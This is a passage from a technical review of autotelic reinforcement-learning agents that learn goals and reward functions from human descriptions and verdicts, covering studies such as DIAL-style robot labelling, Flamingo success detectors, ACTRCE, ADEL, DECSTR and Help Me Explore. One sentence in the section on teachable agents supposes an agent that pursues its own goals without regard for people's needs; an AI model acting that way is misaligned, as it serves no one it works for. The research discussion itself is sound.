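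Workers were asked to name only what the robot had completed. If it tried to pick up a marker and missed, they were to write something like "grasp next to the marker", and if it achieved nothing, "do nothing". This rule matters for a reward function because describing what the robot was trying to do would label a failure as a success.

The reward function is a classifier that takes an image from the start of the episode, a later image and a sentence, and estimates whether the change between the images fulfils the sentence. For positive examples, Nair and colleagues paired the worker's sentence with an image from the first quarter of the episode and one from the last quarter. They made negative examples in two ways:

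- They paired the sentence with images from an episode that had a different sentence, for example "open the left drawer" with images of the robot moving a stapler.
- They kept the right sentence but reversed the order of the images, so that an opening drawer appeared to close. This teaches the classifier to look for a change instead of accepting any scene that contains a drawer.

To act, the robot used a second model to predict the images that various action sequences would lead to, and chose the sequence whose predicted outcome the classifier scored highest. The researchers tested five goals, such as opening a drawer and moving the stapler, with ten trials each.

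| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 66% |
| No reversed images among the negatives | 36% |
| Only the very first and last images as positives | 32% |
| Episodes with "do nothing" or an unclear outcome left in | 26% |

The last row shows why the data needs cleaning. Nair and colleagues discarded 1,400 of the 3,000 episodes because workers had written that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. Discarding these episodes takes little effort, but the workers had spent nearly half their time on them. An autotelic agent early in its training might waste even more of a person's time.

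A simulated version of the experiment suggests that training with a scripted partner could prepare an agent to understand people. A program wrote the training sentences from the simulator's state, and nine volunteers later rephrased the test goals, for example "spin nozzle left" for "turn faucet left". With the rephrased goals, success fell from 56% to 46% for an agent with a pre-trained language encoder, and from 40% to 21% for one without. IMAGINE's encoder learns every word from its partner, so its success would probably also fall sharply.

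### Marking progress and mistakes in a simulated house

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) collected positive and negative marks on behaviour rather than written descriptions of it. In a simulated house full of toys and furniture, one person gave instructions or asked questions, and an agent or another person responded. Raters later watched the recordings from the responder's viewpoint, with the dialogue, and marked moments when the responder made progress or a mistake. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, picking up the duck deserved a positive mark and wandering into another room a negative one. The raters made 5.1 million marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 per five-minute episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

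The researchers could have asked which of two episodes was better, a common way to collect human preferences. But two free-form episodes may have little in common, so they compared moments within one episode instead. A positive mark between an earlier moment and a later one implies that the rater prefers the later one. A network, U, learns to score each moment on the basis of everything the agent has seen and heard so far. If u₁ is its score for the earlier moment and u₂ its score for the later one, the loss, which training tries to reduce, depends on the marks in between:

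- Only positive marks: −ln σ(u₂ − u₁)
- Only negative marks: −ln σ(u₁ − u₂)
- No marks: C × (u₂ − u₁)²

C is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts a difference in scores into a probability. Suppose the agent picks up the duck and gets a positive mark. If the score rises by 1, σ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, but if the score falls by 1, the loss is 1.31. Training pushes the score up across positive marks and down across negative ones, and keeps it level where there are none. It excludes pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them.

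When a rater fails to mark a moment of progress, the last of these rules wrongly trains the network to treat that moment as making no difference. This is a milder error than the one closed-world labelling makes when it treats an unmentioned success as a failure.

After learning by imitating people, the agent continued to imitate them while also training on a reward equal to the change in U at each step. In live sessions, people judged that it succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of human players' success rate. On a hand-written test of placing one object next to another, it did about twice as well as an agent trained only by imitation, although it had never trained on that test's reward.

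For comparison, Abramson and colleagues trained an agent on the exact rewards from six such tests, and it did well on the tests but poorly on instructions that people had made up. In LE2 and AGILE, the true reward was the standard a learned reward should match. In the simulated house, however, exact tests for a few goals were less useful than imperfect human judgments about everything people might ask for.

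Abramson and colleagues warn that their reward function is reliable only for behaviour similar to what human raters saw, so people have to keep rating as the agent changes. For a tower-building task, they collected 55,000 episodes, trained an agent, collected 66,000 more with that agent and trained again. The second agent did better than human players. They also point out that raters tend to judge the current moment, so an agent might avoid a step that usually looks like a mistake, even when it is the only way to reach the goal.

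### Success verdicts and new conditions

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, used a simpler kind of judgment. People watched a recording and said whether the agent had completed its task and, if so, at which frame. When several raters disagreed, the researchers used the majority judgment. The researchers then fine-tuned the vision-language model Flamingo to answer questions such as "Did the agent successfully place the cactus left of the sofa?"

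The study used 546,887 training episodes for the simulated house and compared Flamingo with a classifier that another team had designed specifically for the house. The figures are balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 50%.

| Test episodes | Fine-tuned Flamingo | Purpose-built classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 83.4% | 80.6% |
| Familiar tasks, new agents | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| New tasks, new agents | 59.3% | 49.9% |

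Human raters score about 88% on the same measure, because they disagree with one another. On familiar tasks, both classifiers scored only a few points lower, even when the agents were new. This is encouraging for an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns, although none of these agents had been trained to get high scores from the classifier. New tasks, which included words missing from the training instructions, such as "hit" and "square", were much harder. Flamingo's general training probably included such words, whereas IMAGINE's training did not include "flower", but Flamingo still did only slightly better than guessing.

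The second experiment used a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears of three sizes. People labelled 101,789 demonstrations, judging each one on all six tasks. The purpose-built classifiers were at least 97% accurate under familiar conditions, and Flamingo ranged from 82% to 96%. When the researchers switched to a camera behind the basket, the accuracy of some of the purpose-built classifiers fell almost to chance, while Flamingo's stayed between 76% and 91%. Extra objects in the basket hardly affected Flamingo but lowered the other classifiers' accuracy by up to 27 percentage points.

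A policy could still learn despite Flamingo's mistakes. The researchers trained each policy to imitate only the demonstrations that its classifier had accepted. When tested on inserting the large gear, the policy trained with Flamingo succeeded in 30% of 100 trials, and the one trained with the more accurate classifier succeeded in 33%. As with DIAL, learning by imitation may have made the policy more tolerant of wrong labels.

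### Describing compared with answering yes or no

None of these studies asked people both to describe and to judge the same episodes, so any comparison is indirect.

Entering a yes or no takes less time than writing a sentence, but with long recordings, people spend most of their time watching. In *Counsel* (2026), reviewers took 20 to 30 minutes to check one record of a language-model agent's work for errors. The form of the question can also greatly affect how long labelling takes and how often reviewers accept the labels. In *Grana* (2026), 12 annotators labelled 100 robot recordings in several ways. Marking where each subtask began and ended took 1.1 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 96% of the results without changes. Numerical scoring took 2.6 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 76%.

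Descriptions can cover goals that nobody has thought of. One of the robot's common achievements on the desk was "reach the plastic hole with the green marker", which is not an obvious goal to ask about in advance. A yes-or-no verdict covers only one goal, which someone has to name first. The labels for the gear robot are as complete as an exhaustive partner's, but they required six verdicts per episode, or about 611,000 in total. Using this method for the goals that IMAGINE's partner describes would take 192 verdicts per episode.

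Both descriptions and verdicts can be ambiguous. "Open the drawer" doesn't specify which drawer or how far to open it, and an annotator giving a verdict has to decide how strict to be. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 episodes from the simulated house in which annotators had marked a human player's attempt as a failure. The player was at fault in 59, and the annotator had made a mistake in 11. In another 15 the annotator had been too strict, for example by rejecting a row of potted plants because they were lying on their sides. The remaining 15 were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about colours such as pink. The review looked only at rejected attempts, so it doesn't show how often annotators accept failures.

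People find it harder to agree on a list of labels than on a single verdict. In *LocalLSTC* (2026), two people reviewed 185 recordings of agents using a computer. They agreed 87.6% of the time on whether the agent had lost control of the task in any way, but they chose exactly the same set of labels for only 63.2% of the recordings. They were choosing from a short list of failure types, whereas two people imitating IMAGINE's partner would have to agree on which of 192 sentences were true.

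### How people depart from the scripted partner

Unlike IMAGINE's partner, people make mistakes, leave things out and aren't always present. They also vary their wording.

People say much less than a scripted partner does. Lynch and Sermanet asked only for the main actions, and Nair and colleagues asked for one sentence, whereas a scripted partner would give five after the agent grasped a red lamp. None of the four main studies measured what share of true descriptions people leave out, or which ones. An agent would need to know that share to correct for the omissions. People probably leave out whatever seems obvious, so the omissions are unlikely to be random.

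People's wording varies considerably, with 1,699 different sentences among the 6,000 about the desk robot. Among the episodes that Nair and colleagues kept, "open the left drawer" appears 140 times and "open left drawer" 101 times. Their rule for making negatives treats these as different goals, so some images of the left drawer opening become negative examples for "open the left drawer". If they kept both sentences for each of the 1,600 episodes, this affects about 3% of that goal's mismatched examples. The problem is worse for rare and general sentences. One worker's "pull the drawer out" also fits the episodes described by at least 422 other sentences, about 13% of the total. A pre-trained encoder should reduce this problem because it gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the positive examples for one wording partly offset the false negatives for another.

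Examples can make people's wording more uniform. Five of the 25 most common sentences match examples from the workers' instructions word for word, including the odd phrase "grasp next to the marker". Uniform wording may help an agent with a small vocabulary, but examples could also influence what people notice, as they did with LMA3's describer.

People also describe intentions. "Reach for the stapler" states a purpose as well as a movement, and someone who sees a hand stop just short of a lamp might say that the agent tried to grasp it. An agent that ignored the word "tried" would wrongly record a success. The rule to name only completed actions is meant to prevent this, but Nair and colleagues don't report how often workers broke it. They report that workers sometimes wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure.

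### Agreement in recent datasets

Since 2025, several research groups have published people's judgments of agents that use phones, websites or desktop computers. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 attempts at phone tasks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) measured agreement on whether an agent had fully completed a task involving several applications. *Hippo* (2026) had people distinguish genuine successes on websites from lucky ones.

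| Dataset | People who judged each attempt | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | 2 to 4 | 88.4% | – |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | 2, for a 30% sample | 89.2% to 98.6% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| *Hippo* | 2 | 97.5% | 0.95 |
| *LocalLSTC* | 2 | 87.6% | 0.75 |

Cohen's κ corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

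κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

The highest agreement reported for *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* is 98.6%, with a κ of 0.86. Together these values imply a chance agreement of about 90%, which happens when nearly all of an agent's attempts have the same outcome. The 98.6% is therefore less impressive than the 97.5% for *Hippo*, where about half of the sampled attempts were genuine successes.

Even when annotators agree often, many of their positive verdicts can be wrong. If two people make mistakes independently and equally often, an agreement of 88.4% means that each is right about 94% of the time. If such a person is equally likely to misjudge a success or a failure, and the agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, only about 45% of the person's positive verdicts would be correct. A majority vote of three such people would raise this to 83%. *OSReward* (2026) uses three annotators for every attempt,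 and each of them reads every screenshot and action before deciding. This is practical for building a test set, but an agent practising for thousands of episodes would need a method that takes less human effort.

Annotators can also agree on a wrong verdict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) contains 1,302 attempts at tasks on websites, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded, caused side effects or involved needless repetition. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 attempts that had been judged successful, and the expert found that 8 had failed. In one, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

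People can notice things that a script was not written to check. *CUARewardBench* (2025) uses human verdicts even though its tasks come with scripts that test for success. Its annotators also check whether the agent made any unwanted changes that someone would have to fix.

Robot datasets report less about their annotators. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) notes that the large public collections include no measure of annotation quality. The human-checked test set of *RoboReward* has 2,831 examples, but only one person checked each, so agreement can't be calculated. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) provides rarer data, with 4,545 failed attempts by real robots, along with 657 successes, annotated with what went wrong and how to correct it. Such near misses could teach a reward function to distinguish touching an object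 from grasping it.

Classifiers trained on verdicts still do best close to their training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports that a classifier trained on 52,598 episodes reached a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on new recordings of one type of robot. Navasardyan and colleagues tested 13 other models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, and the best averaged 77%. Models fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than the general-purpose models they were based on, wherever the two could be compared directly. An autotelic agent would face this problem continually, because it seeks out situations that nobody has labelled.

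Each person can provide more labels if a model drafts them first. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a model proposed events in robot videos, and annotators checked them and added any it had missed. An autotelic agent could similarly list likely descriptions after grasping a red lamp. The person would tick the true ones, and each unticked description would be an actual negative example rather than an assumed one. The list would have to be short, and people might approve plausible sentences without looking closely.

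## Comparison experiments that use descriptions without learning a reward from them

An agent can learn from descriptions without training a classifier to judge success. ACTRCE uses them to relabel episodes and takes its rewards from the simulator. ADEL uses no reward and trains its policy directly on descriptions of its own behaviour. DECSTR checks success with built-in tests and uses descriptions only to learn what sentences mean. Comparing these systems with IMAGINE gives some idea of when a learned reward is useful.

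### ACTRCE: descriptions as substitute goals

*ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) adds a teacher that gives descriptions to an ordinary instruction-following agent. In the main test, the agent moves around a room from the 3D game *Doom*, seeing only the view in front of it, and follows instructions such as "Go to the green torch". The episode ends when the agent reaches any object or after 30 steps. The simulator gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right object.

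The teacher is a scripted partner. If the agent was told to go to the armor but reached the blue torch, the teacher names the blue torch, and the agent stores the episode with that sentence as its goal and a reward of 1. A second teacher names an object that the agent did not reach, and the agent stores the episode under that goal with a reward of 0. This is hindsight relabelling in which a partner picks the substitute goals. Because the second teacher names a goal the agent failed to reach, the agent never has to count an unmentioned goal as a failure.

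The table gives success rates, averaged over two training runs.

| Task | No descriptions | With descriptions | With descriptions, on new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach one of seven objects | 8% | 80% | 76% |
| Reach two of five objects | 11.5% | 97% | 83% |

The gain was much smaller on an easier task, reaching one of five objects. The agent without descriptions succeeded 73% of the time, and the one with them 83%. Descriptions help most when an agent would otherwise hardly ever succeed.

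The agent also needed few descriptions. When the teacher spoke only during the first 10% of training on the seven-object task, the success rate was 75%, and when it spoke only during the first 1%, the rate was still 73%. Chan and colleagues infer from this that the method would place little burden on a person. But the simulator kept rewarding the agent for every instruction after the teacher stopped, and the early descriptions probably helped the agent succeed often enough to learn from those rewards. An autotelic agent has no such reward, so the 1% result is weak evidence of how many descriptions it would need.

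In another of their experiments, an agent in a grid world had to reach coloured squares without stepping in lava. When the teacher described only desirable outcomes, the agent's success fell from 83% to 63% as the number of lava squares rose from three to six. When the teacher also described stepping in lava, success stayed at about 80%. Reaching lava is useless in itself, but it takes much the same steering as reaching a goal, so a partner who comments only on what seems worthwhile may deprive the agent of useful practice.

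### ADEL: descriptions that train the policy directly

*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) trains an agent without a reward. After each attempt at a request, the teacher only describes what the agent did, in the same language as the requests, and the agent uses the description to update its policy.

ADEL treats each of the teacher's descriptions as a request that the agent has just fulfilled. If the agent walks to the bedroom when asked for the kitchen, it stores the walk as a correct example of "walk to the bedroom". ADEL then trains the agent to imitate its own stored behaviour by maximising the sum of log π(a | s, d) over all stored steps, where π(a | s, d) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s when asked for d.

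Early in training, the agent's behaviour gives the teacher little to describe, so ADEL also uses an exploratory policy. It follows this policy with probability λ and the agent's own policy with probability 1 − λ, and λ shrinks towards zero during training. The exploratory policy can learn from unlabelled examples of sensible behaviour, such as paths through a house that don't go round in circles.

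Nguyen and colleagues tested ADEL on two tasks. In the first, the agent had to follow directions through photorealistic houses. In the second, it had to edit words on request, for example replacing every "n" with "c", by writing a regular expression, a compact code for finding and changing text. The last two columns show how many responses the teacher gave before the agent reached 30% success at navigation or 85% at editing.

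| Feedback | Navigation success | Editing success | Responses, navigation | Responses, editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 93.0% | 45,000 | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% | 406,000 | 573,000 |
| Reward for success | 20.5% | 0% | Not reached | Not reached |
| Reward for closeness to the goal | 11.3% | 0% | Not reached | Not reached |

Agents that learned from descriptions performed almost as well as those that learned from demonstrations and far better than those that learned from rewards. The advantage over rewards may owe as much to good exploration as to richer feedback, because ADEL scored only 0% on navigation and 0.2% on editing without its exploratory policy. The comparison is also less clear because the agents that learned from rewards received them only at the end of an episode and did not relabel their failures.

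One person could not practically supply 406,000 descriptions, which would take about 3,400 hours at 30 seconds each. The teachers were models trained on requests that people had written. When the agent's behaviour was nearly correct, the teacher used one of the human requests for that task instead of generating its own sentence. The agent therefore got its most reliable descriptions when it was close to success, which may not happen with a human teacher.

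#### The guarantee

Nguyen and colleagues prove that a version of ADEL converges when each episode consists of a single action. For any starting state,

‖P* − (P₁ + … + Pₜ)/t‖ ≤ (1/σ) × √(2 ln A ÷ t)

Here P* is the distribution of behaviour that would fulfil the requests, Pₙ is the agent's distribution in the nth round of training, t is the number of rounds and A is the number of possible actions. As t grows, the agent's average behaviour approaches P*. Drawing behaviour from P* and asking the teacher to describe it would then be enough to train a nearly optimal policy. Increasing the number of possible actions from a thousand to a million only doubles the number of rounds needed.

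The quantity σ measures how well descriptions distinguish one action from another. It is the smallest singular value of the table that gives the probability of each description for each action. If a teacher says "you grasped a lamp" whether the lamp is red or blue, the two actions have identical entries in the table, so σ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. Halving σ quadruples the number of rounds.

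The proof also assumes that the teacher's descriptions match the meaning of the requests perfectly, and that the policy can represent the best solution and fits the data perfectly in every round. It counts training rounds but not the descriptions needed in each round, so it doesn't contradict the later result by Misra and colleagues that, in general, an agent's regret must grow with the number of possible responses.

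Misra and colleagues also show how an agent can avoid that limit. They assume that the probability of a description x, given a response y in situation s, has the form f(x) · g(y, s), where f and g each produce a short list of d numbers. The regret of their algorithm, LORIL, then grows with √T and depends on d, but not on the number of responses. The agent learns f from the teacher, but it must be given g, a representation of behaviour that already captures what the descriptions are about.

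### DECSTR: skills first, sentences afterwards

DECSTR builds in such a representation. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) trained this agent to control a simulated robot arm facing a red, a green and a blue block. The agent first learns to arrange the blocks without language, then learns what sentences about them mean.

The engineers give DECSTR two relations, "close" and "above". Three pairs of blocks can be close, and there are six ways for one block to be above another, so a list of nine zeros and ones describes any arrangement. If all three blocks are close together and blue is above red, the list is 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0. The arm can produce 35 of the 512 possible lists, but the agent doesn't know in advance which ones. It adds each list it happens to produce to its goals, and gives itself a reward when the current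 list matches the goal exactly.

DECSTR groups its goals by when it discovered them. It chooses a group with probability proportional to (1 − C) × |LP|, where C is the agent's recent success rate on those goals and LP is the change in that rate. This favours groups with a low success rate that is rising or falling. Since the test of success is exact, false positives can't be mistaken for progress. The agent mastered all 35 arrangements with help from the social partner. In some episodes the partner started the scene with a stack already built, and in half of them it put a block in the gripper. Without this help the agent did significantly worse.

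#### From a sentence to a set of arrangements

After skill training, a scripted partner describes one change in each trajectory, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". The resulting 5,000 examples each contain the starting arrangement, the sentence and the final arrangement. A network called the goal generator learns from these examples to turn a sentence into arrangements that satisfy it.

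The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which has an encoder and a decoder. During training, the encoder compresses a complete example into a probability distribution over lists of 27 numbers. The decoder receives a list drawn from that distribution, along with the starting arrangement and the sentence, and learns to reconstruct the final arrangement. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also keeps the encoder's distributions close to a standard bell curve. After training, the agent no longer needs the encoder. To follow an instruction, it draws 27 random numbers from the bell curve and gives them to the decoder with the current arrangement and the sentence, so the same instruction can produce different arrangements.

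If all three blocks are apart and the instruction is "put red close_to green", one draw might produce 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0, which the arm can achieve by pushing the red block next to the green one. Another might produce 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0, with blue on top of red and green beside them. The agent could also build a pyramid or a pile of three. If it fails at one arrangement, it can draw another. In the companion paper *Language-Conditioned Goal Generation*, Colas, Akakzia and colleagues (2020) point out that sets of arrangements also make logical operations simple. For "and" the agent takes the arrangements that two sets share, for "or" it merges the sets, and for "not" it takes every other arrangement it has discovered.

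On its first attempt, DECSTR followed 89% of single instructions and 74% of logical combinations. With up to five attempts, these figures rose to 99% and 94%.

#### Tests on new sentences and scenes

Akakzia and colleagues measured the share of generated arrangements that satisfied the sentence (the valid share) and the share of all satisfying arrangements that appeared in 100 draws (coverage). For a given start and sentence, an average of 16.7 arrangements satisfied the sentence, but the training data contained only 3.4 of them.

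| What is new | Valid share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the final arrangements | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| The pairing of a start with a sentence | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| The starting arrangement | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| The sentence | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Both the start and the sentence | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The same numbers appear in the companion paper with the two labels swapped, so the labels are wrong in one of the papers. Either way, every score is at least 0.90, much higher than the F1 of 0.64 that IMAGINE's reward function achieved on withheld goals.

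DECSTR's tests were easier, however. Only two sentences were new, "put green on_top_of red" and "put blue far_from red", and the partner could express the same things in other words, such as "put green above red". The generator therefore had to handle new wordings for changes it had already learned, whereas IMAGINE's reward function had to judge whether plants had grown when no training sentence had described a plant growing. Two of DECSTR's five tests also contained only two pairs of a starting state and a sentence.

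#### Comparison with direct language goals

Akakzia and colleagues also trained a version whose policy receives the sentence instead of an arrangement. They describe it as IMAGINE with a perfect reward function and no imagined goals.

| | DECSTR | Direct language goals |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the first attempt | 89% | 76% |
| Success within five attempts | 99% | 76% |
| Random instructions followed in a row | 14.9 | 3.0 |
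| Different arrangements in 50 attempts at one instruction | 17.1 | 4.2 |

The last row covers only the instructions that the language version could follow. That version learned to move blocks together and apart but never to stack them. Of the 102 sentences in the list, 24 are instructions to stack blocks, so an agent that failed only those would succeed on 78, or 76%.

The comparison may be unfair. According to the paper, the language version trained for 14,000 episodes, while DECSTR needed about 1.24 million to reach 95% success on its arrangements. Unless the smaller figure is a misprint, the language version may have failed to stack blocks because it trained too little. Variety also isn't always an advantage, since someone who asks for the red block to be close to the green one probably doesn't want a pyramid.

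### What changes without a learned reward

| | Can it judge success without the partner? | Can it practise goals nobody has described? | What must engineers build in? | Where do description errors enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTRCE | No, the simulator does | Yes, if the simulator can test them | A test for every goal | The policy's training data |
| ADEL | No | It can try, but gets no feedback | A source of sensible exploration | The policy's training data |
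| DECSTR | Yes, for arrangements | Yes, any arrangement it has produced | The two relations | The goal generator |
| IMAGINE | Yes, for sentences | Yes, including ones it imagines | Separate objects and their properties | The reward function, and through it the policy |

Nguyen and colleagues contrast ADEL with several systems in which the agent can compute a reward for any goal, including ACTRCE and IMAGINE. But if the simulators for these two systems stopped providing rewards and descriptions, IMAGINE could keep practising with the reward function it had learned, while ACTRCE would have nothing to learn from. ADEL would also stop learning. It might follow a new request made of familiar words, but more attempts wouldn't improve it unless somebody described them.

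DECSTR can practise alone indefinitely, and a wrong description can't damage its skills, because it finishes learning them before the descriptions begin. If the partner mixed up "above" and "below", the generator would learn the mistake, and the agent would put green on red when asked to put red on green. It would count this as a success because the blocks match the goal it generated, but judged against the sentence, it is a false positive. Correcting the mistake requires only new descriptions and a few minutes of training the generator, whereas IMAGINE would have to retrain its reward function and then the policy that had learned from it.

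Omissions from the descriptions do little harm in the three systems because none of them treats an unmentioned goal as a failure. DECSTR's partner mentions only one change per trajectory, but the generator still finds most of the arrangements that fit a sentence. IMAGINE's closed-world labelling would turn the same omissions into false negatives.

### The argument over built-in tests

Akakzia and colleagues argue for separating skills from language partly because infants pursue goals before they can talk. An agent like IMAGINE needs sentences before it can pursue any goal. They also argue that choosing a few relations takes less knowledge than listing every goal and writing a reward for each. DECSTR's engineers didn't have to work out which 35 arrangements were possible. Because DECSTR chooses as goals only arrangements it has already produced, it doesn't practice impossible goals such as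 growing a lamp.

The main objection to fixed relations is that they limit which goals can exist. Colas, who also worked on DECSTR, and colleagues write in their survey of autotelic agents that choosing goals from a predefined, bounded space does not solve the problem of acquiring skills autonomously. If a person tells DECSTR that it has turned the green block upside down, the generator cannot connect the sentence to anything, however often the person repeats it, because none of the nine entries records which way up a block is. IMAGINE could add the sentence to its goals and learn to recognise the outcome, provided the state it receives includes the block's orientation. Engineers limit both agents by deciding what they observe, but DECSTR's engineers also decide which differences count as goals.

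Adding more blocks doesn't remove this limit. GANGSTR, the successor to DECSTR in *Help Me Explore* (2022), handles five blocks, which allows many more arrangements but no new kinds of relation. Sigaud and colleagues add that because DECSTR acquires its skills before language plays any part, a partner can't use descriptions to influence which skills it acquires.

Akakzia and colleagues tested a version of DECSTR whose goals were target coordinates for each block instead of the relations. It learned faster, reaching 95% success after about 708,000 episodes instead of 1.24 million. But a goal generator trained on the same descriptions found at most 6% of the correct arrangements, and none for new sentences. Much of DECSTR's success with language therefore depends on the relations. Each of the partner's sentences describes a change in one of the nine entries, so the engineers had matched the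 agent's goals to its future vocabulary before it received any descriptions.

An agent might instead learn its relations from experience. Gopalan, Rosen and colleagues have a robot learn abstract symbols from demonstrations and then connect language to them. They report that this takes much less data than mapping language directly to movements. Engineers no longer need to choose the relations, but somebody has to provide the demonstrations.

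## Proposals and first trials of autotelic agents that people can teach

An autotelic agent can become very good at things that nobody wants done. Sigaud and colleagues begin their proposal for teachable agents with the extreme case of a program that decides what to do without regard for people's needs, which they conclude would be useless and perhaps dangerous. An agent that pursues only the goals people give it, by contrast, needs somebody to monitor its progress and think of new tasks for as long as it keeps learning.

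Sigaud and colleagues look to research on education for a middle course. That research distinguishes direct instruction, free play and guided play, in which the child explores and an adult occasionally steps in to make the exploration more fruitful. They cite evidence that children learn best through guided play, and say that AI research had no equivalent. The agent they propose would choose its own goals, but people could influence which goals it can represent and how often it chooses them.

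They acknowledge that the analogy has a weakness, since guided play works partly because children are very good at being taught. Much of the proposal is therefore a list of what children and their tutors do that agents and their partners don't.

### A checklist of 19 properties

The list covers the learner, the tutor (the social partner in a teaching role) and their exchanges. Sigaud and colleagues use it to grade three agents: IMAGINE, DECSTR, and DECSTR's successor GANGSTR, which they assess together with its simulated tutor.

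| Property | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learner** | | | |
| Sets its own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps learning new goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns a new task in a few trials | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builds hard skills out of easier ones | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to social signals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learns language proficiently | Partly | Partly | No |
| Recognises when someone is teaching it | No | No | No |
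| Learns by watching others | No | No | No |
| Has a model of the tutor | No | No | Yes |
| Internalizes the tutor's guidance | No | No | Yes |
| Infers why the tutor gave a signal | No | No | No |
| **Tutor** | | | |
| Keeps the learner interested in a goal | No | No | Yes |
| Sets tasks just beyond the learner's reach | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Gives demonstrations designed to teach | No | No | No |
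| Has a model of the learner | No | No | Yes |
| **Exchanges** | | | |
| Tutor teaches through words or gestures | Partly | No | Partly |
| Tutor teaches by performing the task | No | No | No |
| Learner communicates what it has understood | No | No | No |
| Learner's actions show the tutor what it can do | Yes | No | Yes |

Two of the failures that all three agents share matter most for learning from descriptions. Adults use eye contact, pointing and exaggerated movements when they teach, and children take these as signs that what follows is meant for them. Children also consider why the adult chose to show or say that particular thing. IMAGINE does neither and treats "you grasp red lamp" only as a fact about the scene. Its scripted partner gives every description that applies, so there is no choice of description for the agent to interpret.

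The grades are judgements, and several of the graders also built the agents. Some of the grades are debatable. GANGSTR gets a "yes" for having a model of the tutor, although it only stores the tutor's suggestions. According to the table, GANGSTR's tutor does not teach through the task itself, but according to the accompanying text, GANGSTR responds to such teaching. IMAGINE gets a "no" for internalizing guidance, but Colas and colleagues, some of whom were also graders, present it as an example of an agent that has internalized language.

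### Suggesting goals: the Help Me Explore trial

GANGSTR controls the same kind of simulated robot arm as DECSTR and uses the same two relations, but it has five blocks, so describing an arrangement takes a list of 30 zeros and ones. Of the about a billion possible lists, around 70,000 describe arrangements the arm can physically produce. GANGSTR keeps a map of the arrangements it has discovered, with estimates of how reliably it can get from one to the next, and uses the map to break difficult goals into steps.

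In *Help Me Explore*, a simulated partner suggests goals in a fraction of the episodes. The partner first suggests a goal at the edge of what the agent knows, such as a stack of three blocks. If the agent builds the stack, the partner suggests an arrangement that the agent has never produced but could reach by moving one more block, such as a stack of four. If the agent fails at this second goal, it stores the pair of goals. The agent practises alone in the remaining episodes, half of them on goals it discovered itself and half on the stored pairs.

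The researchers tested the agents on 264 goals from 11 classes, including stacks, pyramids and combinations of the two. All the agents with a partner beat the solitary agent by more than 30%. Suggestions in only 0.1% of episodes made a significant difference, and agents that received them in 0.2% of episodes, or one in 500, mastered every class. Agents that received suggestions in 5% or 20% of episodes learned faster than one that received them in every episode.

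The solitary agent never discovered stacks of four or five. It discovered two stacks of two but couldn't build them reliably, and agents with a partner began to improve at this only once the partner suggested it. Suggestions therefore helped with practice as well as discovery. Rehearsing failures mattered most when suggestions were rare. An agent that didn't rehearse struggled when the partner made suggestions 0.2% of the time, but at 20% it still mastered everything, only more slowly. When the agent rehearsed and suggestions came 20% of the time, the partner had nothing new to suggest after about 30% of training.

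One agent without a partner favoured classes of goals on which it was making progress, and it did better than one that chose goals at random. Another favoured goals whose difficulty it was unsure about, and it did no better than random choice. Neither matched the agent whose partner suggested goals in 0.2% of episodes, because both could choose only among goals they had already reached.

Sigaud and colleagues see a parallel between guided play and the advantage of occasional suggestions over constant ones. The parallel is suggestive, but the advantage was in speed, and the partner that made suggestions in every episode was not a strict instructor, because it still chose each goal to suit what the agent could already do.

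This partner also has far more information than a person would, with a complete map of the possible goals and a record of every arrangement the agent has discovered. It gives the agent a list of zeros and ones, which the agent interprets perfectly, instead of using language. A person could look at a stack of three and suggest adding a fourth block, but couldn't remember which of 70,000 arrangements the agent had already produced, so some suggestions would be too easy and others impossible. Under GANGSTR's built-in tests, the agent would never receive a reward for an impossible goal, but it might keep rehearsing it.

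An agent with a learned reward function would need examples of success as well as suggested goals. If a partner only suggested "grow any cactus" to IMAGINE, the agent would know what to try but would have no example of success. A partner who also described the result later would provide that example. *Help Me Explore* does not test this combination of suggestions and descriptions.

### Choosing between its own goals and the tutor's

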